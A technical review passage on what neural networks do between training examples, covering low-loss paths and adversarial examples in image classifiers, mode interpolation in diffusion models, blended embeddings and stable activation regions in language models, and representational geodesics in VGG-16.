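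Vrabel and colleagues obtained similar results with a vision transformer on ImageNet and with three smaller networks on CIFAR-10. Newer transformers, trained with heavy image augmentation and extensive pretraining, were less confident. Their lowest loss on any validation image was about 0.05, so no image met the threshold of 0.001, and paths between images typically needed three or more segments. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, some pairs of images had no barrier between them. The researchers suspect that CIFAR-10 test images also occur in the training set and that the network had memorised them.

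### A low-loss path can look the same as a high-loss one

B and B′ are almost indistinguishable to the eye. The largest pixel value in the difference between them is only 1 to 5 per cent of the largest pixel value in the original image. The same holds all along the path. A point that lies a fraction t of the way from A to B′ is

A + t(B′ − A) = [A + t(B − A)] + t(B′ − B)

The part in square brackets is an ordinary blend, and the rest is the pattern B′ − B at reduced strength. Every image on the new path is therefore a blend with the same faint pattern added. The pattern grows from zero at A to full strength at B′, then fades towards C.

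So the path passes through the same overlaid pictures as the straight line, rather than gradually reshaping one jackfruit into another. The network classifies the pictures on the path confidently because of a pattern a person would hardly notice. Vrabel and colleagues point out that their search for B′ resembles the search for an adversarial example. The loss is high at B and low at B′ although the two look alike, so it is a poor guide to what these images show.

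Vrabel and colleagues found stronger evidence for this with synthetic endpoints. They used feature visualisation on GoogLeNet to make two images for the class "golf ball", both starting from random noise. They varied the penalties and random transformations so that one image partly resembled a golf ball and the other contained only a high-frequency pattern. Both images had practically zero loss. The loss rose along the straight blend between them, but a single round of the procedure removed this barrier, and the loss on the new path was close to zero within numerical precision.

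So the set of inputs whose loss for a class is below some threshold contains both object-like pictures and meaningless texture, with a continuous path between them. Vrabel and colleagues call this set the class-optimal manifold and suggest that exploring it could help explain what a network has learned. Exploring it could at least show the variety of images that a network classifies as golf balls. But a path between two images in the set is not evidence that they share any visible feature.

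### Barriers over 5,000 pairs

To compare real images with adversarial examples, Vrabel and colleagues drew seven pairs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and dropped the two pairs whose images differed most in loss. For each of the remaining 5,000 pairs, they calculated the loss at 250 steps along the line between the two images. They then made another 5,000 pairs in which one image was real and the other was a photograph from a different class, altered so that the network gave it the first image's label. The gap for each pair is the peak loss along the line minus the higher of the two endpoint losses.

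| | Two real images | Real image and adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak loss, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Peak loss, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Gap, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Gap, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

At the median peak in loss, the probability of the class was about 0.17 between two real images and about 0.0025 between a real image and an adversarial example.

Many of the real images in this comparison were not confidently classified. The average loss at the worse endpoint of a real pair was 1.27 (the mean peak minus the mean gap), whereas both endpoints in the jackfruit example had a loss of about 10⁻⁴. The gap is therefore a fairer measure of the barrier than the peak, and it gives an even larger contrast with adversarial examples.

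One adversarial example was a photograph of a revolver, altered so that the network classified it as a golf ball. Vrabel and colleagues rerouted the path between this image and one of a real golf ball around the point of highest loss, but the loss still rose well above 0.001 in places, so they had to repeat the procedure on both halves of the path. They suggest that adversarial examples lie closer to the edge of the low-loss region because they are made from images of another class.

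The content of the photographs offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. A blend of two golf-ball photographs gets golf-ball detail from both. An equal blend of a golf ball and an altered revolver contains the revolver at half strength, and the pattern that disguised it is also only at half strength. A low probability for "golf ball" is therefore unsurprising, whether or not adversarial examples have any special position.

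Vrabel and colleagues also used the barriers to detect adversarial examples. They trained a simple classifier on the loss curve between each image and a fixed reference image of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was correct in 93.7 per cent of cases for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small misleading change, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best rival method. For the much simpler fast gradient sign attack, it was correct in only 69.8 per cent of cases, compared with 99.6 per cent for the best rival. On CIFAR-100, it also did slightly worse than the best rival for the DeepFool attack.

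### Blind spots: another class without a barrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues found paths from a picture of a goose to a picture of a Scottish terrier. The paths end at what they call blind spots. These look like images of one class, but the network confidently assigns them to another. The terrier at the end of the path is a slightly altered photograph. For an ordinary ResNet-50, blind spots differed from the target photographs by a root-mean-square average of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two grey levels out of 255.

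That description would also fit an ordinary adversarial example, but the model's confidence along the straight line to each is very different. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images and altered one image in each pair so that the ResNet-50 assigned it to the class of the other. On the straight line between the two images, the median confidence in that class fell almost to zero, which agrees with the high barriers in GoogLeNet. On straight lines to blind spots, confidence was high in the ResNet-50, as described earlier, and averaged 0.94 in DeiT-S, a vision transformer.

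An ordinary attack starts from the photograph of the other class and raises the network's confidence only at that end, whereas the search for a blind spot keeps confidence high all the way from the source image.

Confidence drops rapidly if one extends the line from the source image even slightly past a blind spot, so blind spots are also near the edge of a region. Being near an edge is therefore not enough to create a barrier. An attacker who knew the detector's reference image could try to exploit this by starting the search for a blind spot there, and the loss curve might then have no barrier to detect. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to evade their method could succeed, but they did not test any.

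The search has so much room partly because images have so many dimensions. At any image, the gradient gives the direction in which the confidence changes fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves the confidence almost unchanged. An ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, so there are 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. In a ReLU network each linear region has its own gradient, but a line that crosses n regions still typically leaves about 150,528 − n independent directions at right angles to all n gradients. This does not guarantee that one of these directions leads towards a terrier, but Balasubramanian and colleagues show by experiment that one does.

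Adversarial training does not remove blind spots, so a network can resist small misleading changes and still be insensitive to some very large ones. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, confidence averaged 0.93 along the lines and 0.83 over the triangle between a source image and two blind spots, up from 0.56 over the triangle in the ordinary network. The blind spots matched the target photographs less closely, with a root-mean-square difference of 0.029. In DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the average over the triangle from 0.68 to 0.59.

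### A path in an untrained network

If low-loss paths arose only from what a network learns, a network with random parameters should not have them. Vrabel and colleagues tested this with an untrained ResNet18 that takes images of CIFAR-10 size. An untrained network can't classify photographs meaningfully, so they made each endpoint by starting from faint random noise and optimising the pixels until the loss for a chosen class fell below 0.0005. To obtain two different images, they penalised fine texture in only one of them. When they tried this on an untrained GoogLeNet, the optimiser did not reach a low loss, probably because the input is much larger.

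The straight line between the two synthetic images had a loss barrier, and so did both halves of the path after the first round. After the second round, the path had four straight segments, and the loss was below 0.001 everywhere along it. This path was more complicated than the typical one between two real images in a trained network.

This is a stronger result than finding a path along which an untrained network's label stays the same. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* found that an untrained network can give nearly every image the same label, which makes it easy for a path to stay inside that class. Keeping the probability of that class above 0.999 along the path is much harder. However, the published example from the untrained ResNet18 is one pair of images, and adjusted untrained networks left many of the loops described earlier unfilled.

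### The percolation argument

Vrabel and colleagues propose that such paths result from having very many dimensions. Their argument uses percolation theory, which began as a description of how fluid seeps through porous material. The basic model fills each cell of a large grid independently with probability p. When p is small, the filled cells form small, separate clusters. Above a critical value of p, a cluster spans the whole grid.

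On a flat square grid the critical value is about 0.59. It falls as the number of dimensions d grows, because each cell has 2d neighbours and so more chances to connect. *Effect of Dimensionality on the Percolation Thresholds of Various d-Dimensional Lattices* (2013) gives its leading behaviour as

p_c ≈ 1/(2d)

and *Expansion for the critical point of site percolation* (2019) proves the first three terms of an expansion in powers of 1/(2d). For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR image, the critical value is about 0.00016.

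The argument applies this to a network with random parameters and, for simplicity, a single output between 0 and 1:

1. The output cannot change arbitrarily fast. With high probability there is a number M such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most M·r.
2. One can therefore divide the input space into cells so small that the output hardly varies within any of them.
3. Cover the range of outputs with overlapping intervals of width δ. For δ = 0.1, these are 0 to 0.1, 0.05 to 0.15 and so on, 19 in all. Each cell receives the label of an interval that contains all its outputs.
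4. If two inputs have nearly the same output, their cells share an interval. A chain of neighbouring cells with that label then gives a path along which the output never varies by more than δ.
5. Suppose each cell receives a given label with a probability p of roughly δ, independently of all the others. Finding the chain is then a percolation problem, and p is far above the critical value.

The last step also gives an estimate of how many cells are left out. Let P be the probability that a cell with the right label belongs to the spanning cluster. It fails to belong only if no neighbour both has the label and belongs to the cluster. Vrabel and colleagues count d neighbours and ignore closed loops in the grid, which is a standard approximation in many dimensions, and obtain

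1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≲ e^(−dpP)

With d = 3,072 and p = 0.1, the share left out is below 10⁻¹³³. They therefore conjecture that the probability of no path joining two inputs with similar outputs falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

### Why it is a conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring cells are not independent, and for this reason call their statement a conjecture rather than a theorem. The second step of the argument rules out independence. Neighbouring cells touch, and the output hardly varies within either of them, so their outputs must be nearly equal.

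They expect the true connectivity to be higher than the independent model predicts, because outputs at nearby inputs tend to be positively correlated. That is plausible for many random functions, but positive correlation between neighbours does not guarantee it. For example, the function sin(x₁) of 3,072 variables depends only on the first, and its values at nearby inputs are almost identical. Yet the inputs where it exceeds 0.9 form parallel slabs, and any path from one slab to the next passes through inputs where the function equals −1, however the path moves in the other 3,071 dimensions. Connectivity depends on how the correlation behaves over longer distances and in different directions.

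*Existence of an unbounded nodal hypersurface for smooth Gaussian fields* (Duminil-Copin, Rivera and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for Gaussian fields, which are random functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. For a class of smooth, positively correlated fields in three or more dimensions, the set of points where the field equals a given value close to zero has an unbounded connected piece that visits most of the space. This is relevant because random networks become very close to Gaussian fields as their layers widen (*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

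However, the theorem does not settle the conjecture. It requires correlations to decay quickly with distance, but in a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value exactly doubles each logit, so two inputs on the same ray from the origin have perfectly correlated logits however far apart they are. The theorem also concerns one very large piece and values close to zero, whereas the conjecture requires a path between nearly any two inputs with similar outputs.

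The experiment on the untrained ResNet18 does not directly test the conjecture either, because the conjecture covers inputs chosen independently of the network's parameters, and the optimiser used those parameters to choose both endpoints. The argument also depends on the relevant outputs being reasonably common, and allows exceptions for rare ones. Inputs that an untrained network classifies with a probability above 0.999 are presumably very rare, since it took an optimiser to find them.

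Even a proof of the conjecture would not explain why the paths between real images are nearly straight in trained networks, because a chain of cells found by percolation could wind in every direction. Vrabel and colleagues speculate that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs. One of their suggestions uses the kernel description of training, in which a prediction depends most on the training examples most similar to the input. A blend may be more similar to its own two endpoints than to any other image, and would then receive their shared label.

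They did not test this explanation, but they tracked the straight-line barriers between synthetic images as a ResNet18 trained, using five pairs per class. The average barrier fell early in training and then levelled off, while the variation between pairs grew. Training therefore seems to lower the barriers at first, but something else must affect them later.

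## Between training examples in diffusion models and language models

A classifier only scores the images it receives, so researchers have to supply the ones that lie between training examples. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, makes new images, and some of them lie between training examples without anyone intending it. A language model takes words as input, and there is nothing between two words, but the network converts each word into numbers, which researchers can blend.

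### Why a perfect fit would only reproduce the training set

To train a diffusion model, one adds random noise to the training images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to estimate the noise in each result. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. The estimate is equivalent to the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, explains that for a finite training set the ideal score function has an exact formula:

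s_t(x) = (x̂_t(x) − x) / t

Here t is the variance of the noise, and x̂_t(x) is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to x. Each step moves x towards this average. As the noise decreases, almost all the weight goes to the closest training image, so a model with the exact score function would always end at a training image. The network therefore has to learn a slightly inaccurate score function to produce new images.

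### Two training points on a line

Chen's simplest example has two training points on a line, at −1 and 1. The weighted average is then

x̂_t(x) = tanh(x/t)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When t is small, the average jumps from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as x passes 0. Every point to the left of 0 therefore moves to −1, and every point to the right moves to 1.

The smoothed version replaces the jump with a straight line. It keeps the small-t form of the score near each training point and beyond, but changes it in the middle:

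s(x) = δ/(1−δ) · x/t, for x between −(1−δ) and 1−δ

The width δ shrinks with the noise as δ = κ√t, where κ is a constant. This score pushes points in the middle outwards so weakly that the noise reaches zero before they arrive at a training point. A point at x ends at x/(1−δ) if it starts in the middle stretch, and at the nearest training point otherwise. For t = 0.04 and κ = 2, δ is 0.4, which gives these results:

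| Starting point | End with exact score | End with smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

However, few points start in the middle. If the starting points are the training points plus noise of this variance, only about 2.3 per cent end strictly between −1 and 1, and the rest land on a training point.

Chen attributes the straight line to training, which tends to discourage the sharp bending that a sudden jump requires. The amount of bending is ∫|f″(x)|dx, which is closely related to the size of the weights in a two-layer ReLU network. Chen proves that when t is small, the smoothed score bends at most 1 + 8√ε times the minimum needed to keep the error below ε. For ε = 0.01, that factor is 1.8. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned almost exactly this shape, and a stronger penalty widened the middle stretch.

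The proof applies only when ε is below 0.015, which requires κ to be at least about 1.9. In the two-point example, at most about 3 per cent of samples would then fall between the training points. The theory therefore shows how new samples can arise, but this example produces far less variety than a practical image generator.

In more dimensions, smoothing changes only how samples move along the line through the training points, and denoising still brings every sample onto that line. Stopping the exact process early would instead leave noise in every direction.

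Chen also trained networks on points evenly spaced around a circle, without a penalty on the weights. The generated samples lay on nearly straight lines between neighbouring training points, forming a polygon that came closer to the circle with more training points. Such samples are good approximations when neighbouring training points are close together, but can be badly wrong when the points are far apart.

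### Samples that belong to no group

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied data that fall into separate clusters, or modes, with practically nothing between them. They call a generated sample a hallucination if it would almost never occur in real data. They use "mode interpolation" for hallucinations that lie on the line between two possible real samples.

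The simplest data Aithal and colleagues used were 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so real data practically never fall there. Among 100 million samples from the trained model, some fell in the gaps between the curves. These stray samples became rarer with more training data and with more denoising steps. When the third centre was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the second. With 25 clusters on a square grid, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

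The learned score function changed smoothly between clusters, where the true one changes abruptly. When Aithal and colleagues generated samples with the true score function, none fell between clusters, which is evidence that the smoothing produced the in-between samples.

They then trained a model on black-and-white images divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained two shapes of the same kind, but about 5 per cent of the generated images did.

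Averaging pixels would give two grey squares, so it cannot explain these images, which contain two complete ones. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens inside the network. On a two-dimensional map of one layer's representations, images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom. This is weak evidence, because such maps were unreliable in the hypercube test described earlier. A network could also produce two squares by drawing each part of an image without taking enough account of the rest.

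A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. Aithal and colleagues propose that mode interpolation explains this well-known fault of image generators. For hands, they rely mainly on the analogy with the shapes.

### Detecting the stray samples

At each denoising step, the network's noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished image. This prediction settles for ordinary samples but keeps changing for hallucinated ones. Aithal and colleagues measured the prediction's variance over a chosen range of steps and discarded samples with high variance.

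| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| 25 clusters on a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The figures for hands come from only about 130 images, which the researchers labelled themselves. Even for the shapes, the filter removes about as many valid images as hallucinations. Among 1,000 generated images, about 50 would be hallucinations. The filter would remove about 48 of them and about 48 valid images, leaving a hallucination rate below 0.3 per cent.

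Filtering matters more when a model trains on its own output, because the errors accumulate. After 20 rounds of this on the grid data, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. Removing high-variance samples before each round slowed the build-up of hallucinations.

### Generating with and without fresh noise

The number of stray samples also depends on the sampling procedure. The standard procedure, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at every denoising step. A popular alternative, DDIM, adds none and usually takes fewer steps. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 samples with each procedure from the same network, trained on 25 clusters. DDIM put significantly more samples between clusters, even when it took more steps.

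The two-point example helps explain this. At x = 0 the pulls towards −1 and 1 cancel, so without fresh noise a sample exactly at 0 stays there, and one very close to 0 leaves slowly. Fresh noise can push either sample away. Ashiq and colleagues prove a similar result for well-separated clusters. A DDIM sample first approaches the line between the two nearest clusters and then moves along it. If it is too close to the midpoint with too little time left, it cannot reach either cluster. In their experiments, adding a few DDPM steps at the end reduced the number of stray samples.

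Their proof assumes the exact score function, so they dispute the view that smoothing alone causes mode interpolation. But they note that, in theory, both procedures produce the same distribution of samples when the score is exact. In that case, very few DDIM samples can get stuck. The much higher rate in the experiment therefore probably depends on errors in the learned score, which the fresh noise helps to correct.

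Smoothing also helps to produce good new images, so a sharper fit is not always the remedy. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) explores making the score sharper between clusters, while *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths it to help models generalise. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some in-between samples are desirable, such as images with intermediate attributes absent from the training data.

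The score function can also guide a path between two images. In *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that represents each image with 16,384 numbers. They searched for short paths, measuring distance so that it was longer where images are improbable. In a two-dimensional illustration, the probability fell almost to zero along the straight line but stayed higher along the curved path. The method is meant to keep every image along the path realistic, unlike the search for low-loss paths through classifiers.

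### Blending two words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. OLMo-7B, an open language model, has about 50,000 tokens and represents each with 4,096 numbers. Almost all possible lists of 4,096 numbers therefore correspond to no token, but the rest of the network can still process them.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested blended embeddings in six models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. In one test, they replaced a word in a question with a blend of "apples" and "bananas". When the question was whether these things are red, Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from yes to no as the blend shifted from "apples" to "bananas". When the question was whether these things are a fruit, the answer was yes throughout.

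Asked for the most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models gave "green" partway between apples and bananas. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two with a colour of its own. The softmax offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the logits change in straight lines:

| | Apples | Halfway | Bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for red | 4 | 2 | 0 |
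| Logit for yellow | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Logit for green | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of green | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

Green becomes the most probable answer halfway only because the other two have become less probable. Both apples and bananas can be green, so an intermediate fruit isn't needed to explain the result.

Marro and colleagues also blended 50 pairs of objects in yes-or-no questions, asking about four properties for each pair. They could use only 59 per cent of the cases, because both versions of a question had to contain the same number of tokens. In 21 per cent of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its two endpoint values. The share was 10 per cent for Gemma 2 and 32 per cent for Llama 3. They conclude that simple interpolation cannot explain these results. Their conclusion holds for interpolation between probabilities, but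 the colour example shows that probabilities can leave the range even when every logit changes linearly.

The answers also changed unevenly. The steepest slope, relative to the total change in probability, averaged 6.2, compared with 1 for a straight line. This suggests that much of the change often happened over a short part of the blend.

In another experiment, Marro and colleagues reduced how much individual tokens counted in language models. Transformers, the networks used in these models, have a mechanism called attention that gives each earlier token a weight. The researchers multiplied this weight by a "duration", normally 1, and moved the tokens' positions closer together to match. They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As they reduced the duration of these tokens, the most probable answer changed from 4 to 3, 2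 and 1. Across 200 counting questions, the models gave an average of 2.9 different answers per question as the duration varied. Some change is unsurprising because the procedure alters the network's calculation, but the models were not trained to count fractions of a word.

A straight blend can also produce an embedding of unusual length. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, for example, has a length of about 0.71. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this effect in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked positions. At 99.4 per cent of positions, an equal blend of the mask's embedding and the average embedding of four likely tokens was shorter than both. If a model responds oddly to a blend, the blend's length may therefore be part of the reason.

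### Plateaus and sudden changes

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended activations inside the network rather than embeddings. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. They took the lists for the last token of two prompts after the first layer, A and B, and replaced A with

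A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activations had moved from those for A.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word. In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly and levelled off again. For a pair that differed only in the last word, "mist" or "dust", the change was nearly even. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of activations contains stable regions, within which the output is almost constant, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

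They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The models were OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. For each pair they recorded the steepest slope of the output's relative change, then took the median across pairs. In untrained models the output changed almost evenly along the blend. The median slope rose during training and was higher in larger models. The rise levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one.

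Maps of a plane through three activations in OLMo-7B showed smooth colour gradients before training and distinct patches with increasingly sharp edges as training progressed. In some maps, existing regions appeared to split during training. The jumps were smoother, but still clear, when the researchers blended activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B.

Stable regions are much larger than the regions between the points where individual units switch. Across a typical blend in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign, but the output made only one large jump. The number of units that switched was also a poor guide to how image classifiers behaved.

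The link between the regions and meaning is less certain. The pairs of book passages with the lowest slopes consistently ended in the same token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, while the pairs with the highest slopes ended in different tokens. After one layer, the activation at the last position may still mostly reflect the token there, so the regions could separate tokens rather than the meanings of whole prompts. Also, the experiment changed only the last position and left the rest of the first prompt in place, so for unrelated passages the far end of the blend is a mixture of the two prompts.

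### Which directions leave the plateau

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, so the shortening of straight blends cannot explain these plateaus.

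Some of their directions represented a concept. For gender, they averaged the difference in activations between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They measured how far they had to rotate an activation towards each direction before the output changed by a set amount, and compared this with mixtures of two directions. If u and v are the components of a mixture, each divided by the distance needed along that direction alone, the results fitted the curve

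uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

With p = 2, a mixture needs the same total push as either pure direction. The median p was 2.30 for the concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.02 for random directions. An equal mixture of two concepts therefore needs a push about 5 per cent larger. This small difference also appeared in the other five models.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign of error correction. Language models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so each concept interferes slightly with others. Later layers could suppress that interference while still responding to a real change along one concept's direction. In a small artificial network with known concept directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones. The lower values in language models could therefore result from imperfect estimates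 of the directions.

They also acknowledge that the plateaus may instead arise because training made the models robust to small changes, or because later layers bring slightly unusual activations back towards those that real text produces. In preliminary tests, searching for directions with the highest p did not reliably find meaningful concepts.

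## Image sequences that follow the network's own representation

When a camera pans, the objects in its picture move sideways. Blending the pixels of the first and last frames makes one picture fade into the other, so the images in between are double exposures. A network's response to them is poor evidence about whether one of its layers represents the movement in a simple form.

Hénaff and Simoncelli instead choose a layer and two frames, compute a sequence of images between the frames that takes the shortest possible path through that layer's representation, and look at what the images show. They call this sequence a representational geodesic. If the layer turns a sideways shift into a straight line, the shortest path between two frames of that shift should show the objects shifting.

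### Keeping too much information, or too little

A row of five pixels is enough to show how this works. A white dot of brightness 1 is on pixel 1 in the first image and on pixel 5 in the last, and we consider only rows whose values add up to 1. The dot could move one pixel at a time, or the first image could fade into the last in four equal steps. The length of each path depends on what the layer computes:

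| Output of the layer | Length, moving dot | Length, fade | Sequence selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five pixel values | 5.66 | 1.41 | fade |
| Average position of the brightness | 4 | 4 | fade |
| Average position and spread (variance) | 4 | 9.15 | moving dot |

In the last row, the moving dot gives the outputs (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) and (5, 0), which lie on a straight line. The fade gives (1, 0), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), a much longer path, because two half-bright dots are spread out and a single dot is not. A layer that computes only the average position gives the same outputs for both sequences. The method breaks such ties by choosing the sequence with the smallest pixel changes, which favours the fade.

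The geodesic is therefore wrong if the layer keeps too much information, like the raw pixels, or too little, like the average position alone. An older test detects only the loss of information. It synthesises an image with the same representation as a given photograph, and people judge whether they can see a difference. Raw pixels pass this test, although they have no tolerance for shifts. Fourier magnitudes, which record the strength of each spatial frequency but not its position, fail it. They stay the same when the whole image shifts, but also when each frequency moves by a different amount, which scrambles the picture.

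### Computing the sequence

For a sequence of images x₀, x₁, …, x_N, the length of the path through the representation f is

L = Σ_n ‖f(x_n) − f(x_{n−1})‖

and its energy is

E = Σ_n ‖f(x_n) − f(x_{n−1})‖²

A path's total length L and energy E satisfy L² ≤ N·E, where N is the number of steps, with equality when all the steps are equally long. For example, two steps of lengths 1 and 3 have a total length of 4 and an energy of 10, while two steps of length 2 have the same total length but an energy of 8. Minimising the energy therefore favours paths that are short and evenly spaced.

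Hénaff and Simoncelli used N = 10 steps and fixed the two endpoint images. The optimisation has three stages:

1. Fill in the images between the endpoints with ordinary pixel blends.
2. Adjust all of these images together to minimise E, using 10,000 iterations of Adam and keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
3. Among the sequences that minimise E, look for the one with the smallest energy in pixels, Σ_n ‖x_n − x_{n−1}‖².

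In the last stage, the program calculates the direction that lowers the pixel energy fastest and removes its component along the gradient of E. It takes a small step in the remaining direction, minimises E again, and repeats the process until the sequence converges.

Even the best sequence may not follow a straight line exactly, because some points on the line may not correspond to any image. Hénaff and Simoncelli therefore compare the sequence with the true transformation, such as a series of gradually shifted copies of an image.

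They also point out an advantage of geodesics over measuring distances between representations directly. Stretching or rotating a representation changes those distances without changing the information in it, but leaves geodesics the same. This invariance strictly holds only when the images can follow the straight line. If the path has to bend, stretching some directions more than others can change which path has the lowest energy.

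### Shifts, rotations and enlargements in VGG-16

Hénaff and Simoncelli tested the third pooling layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognise objects. A pooling layer summarises small neighbourhoods of the previous layer's output. VGG-16 uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block and so halves the output's width and height.

The endpoint images differed by a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4 degrees or an enlargement of 10 per cent. These sizes are a compromise, because any representation gives a good sequence when the change is tiny and probably none does when it is very large.

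VGG-16 failed all three tests. The middle image of each sequence was a double exposure, much like a pixel blend. Hénaff and Simoncelli also took one row of pixels from every image and stacked the rows in time order. A steady shift would produce continuous diagonal lines in the stacked picture, but these were broken.

They blame max pooling, which keeps only every second position. This preserves only patterns that repeat no more often than every four positions. Finer patterns turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing, unless blurring removes them first, and taking the maximum over two positions does not blur the signal enough. Three rounds of pooling make the problem worse. One position in the third pooling layer corresponds to eight pixels, so shifting the image by 8 pixels moves the layer's output by one whole position, but the halfway shift of 4 pixels falls between two positions.

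They replaced max pooling with L2 pooling, which squares the values, takes a smoothly weighted average and then the square root:

L2(x) = √(g ∗ x²)

Here g is a blurring window of 6 by 6 positions. A smaller window in one dimension, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ centred on positions 2 and 4, already shows the difference when a single active unit moves from position 2 to position 4:

| Active position | Max pooling over (1, 2) and (3, 4) | L2 pooling around 2 and 4 |
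|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |

With max pooling, the output jumps and then stays still, whereas with L2 pooling it changes gradually, though not in a perfectly straight line.

Replacing the original pooling in VGG-16 with L2 pooling gave sequences close to the true shift, rotation and enlargement, with few aliasing artefacts. The learned filters were unchanged, so they could support these transformations once the pooling allowed it. But the replacement changed both the window size and the rule for combining values, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Hénaff and Simoncelli suggested that retraining the network with L2 pooling might improve object recognition, but they did not test this.

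### Depth and wider pooling

A unit in a deep layer responds to a larger part of the image, its receptive field, than a unit in an early layer. This difference alone might have explained why deeper layers gave better sequences. To check, Hénaff and Simoncelli enlarged the pooling windows of the earlier layers until the receptive fields roughly matched, using windows of 36 by 36 for the first pooling layer, 18 by 18 for the second and 6 by 6 for the third. The sequences for a shifted image still improved from each layer to the next, so receptive field size does not fully explain the improvement.

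They then tried a more natural change, using five frames from the film *Melancholia* in which the camera pans across a room and different parts of the picture shift and grow by different amounts. The modified network's sequence from the first frame to the last followed much of the real movement, but the pixel blend did not.

The main error was that the woven back of a chair drifted the wrong way. If a pattern repeats every 10 pixels, moving it 6 pixels to the right gives the same picture as moving it 4 pixels to the left, and the shorter path goes left. Hénaff and Simoncelli propose fixing this by having deeper layers first determine how the coarse structure moves, then having earlier layers fill in the fine detail.

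### Blending two representations

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2012 that deeper layers flatten the curved surface near which natural data lie, so the average of two representations should correspond to a plausible image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found a way to get such images from a classifier without training a separate generator.

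They used the layer just before the class scores. If R(x) is the representation of image x in that layer, the image for a blending weight λ is

x_λ = argmin_x ‖λR(x₁) + (1−λ)R(x₂) − R(x)‖

Here "argmin" means the image x that minimises the distance. Each value of λ requires a separate search, and nothing in the formula makes the images for nearby values of λ resemble each other. The optimiser took 10,000 gradient steps for each image. Manifold mixup also blends representations, but it does so to train a network, whereas this method keeps the network fixed.

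The results depend on how the network was trained. Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training replaces the usual loss on each image with the highest loss that a small change δ can cause:

minimise over θ the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y; θ)

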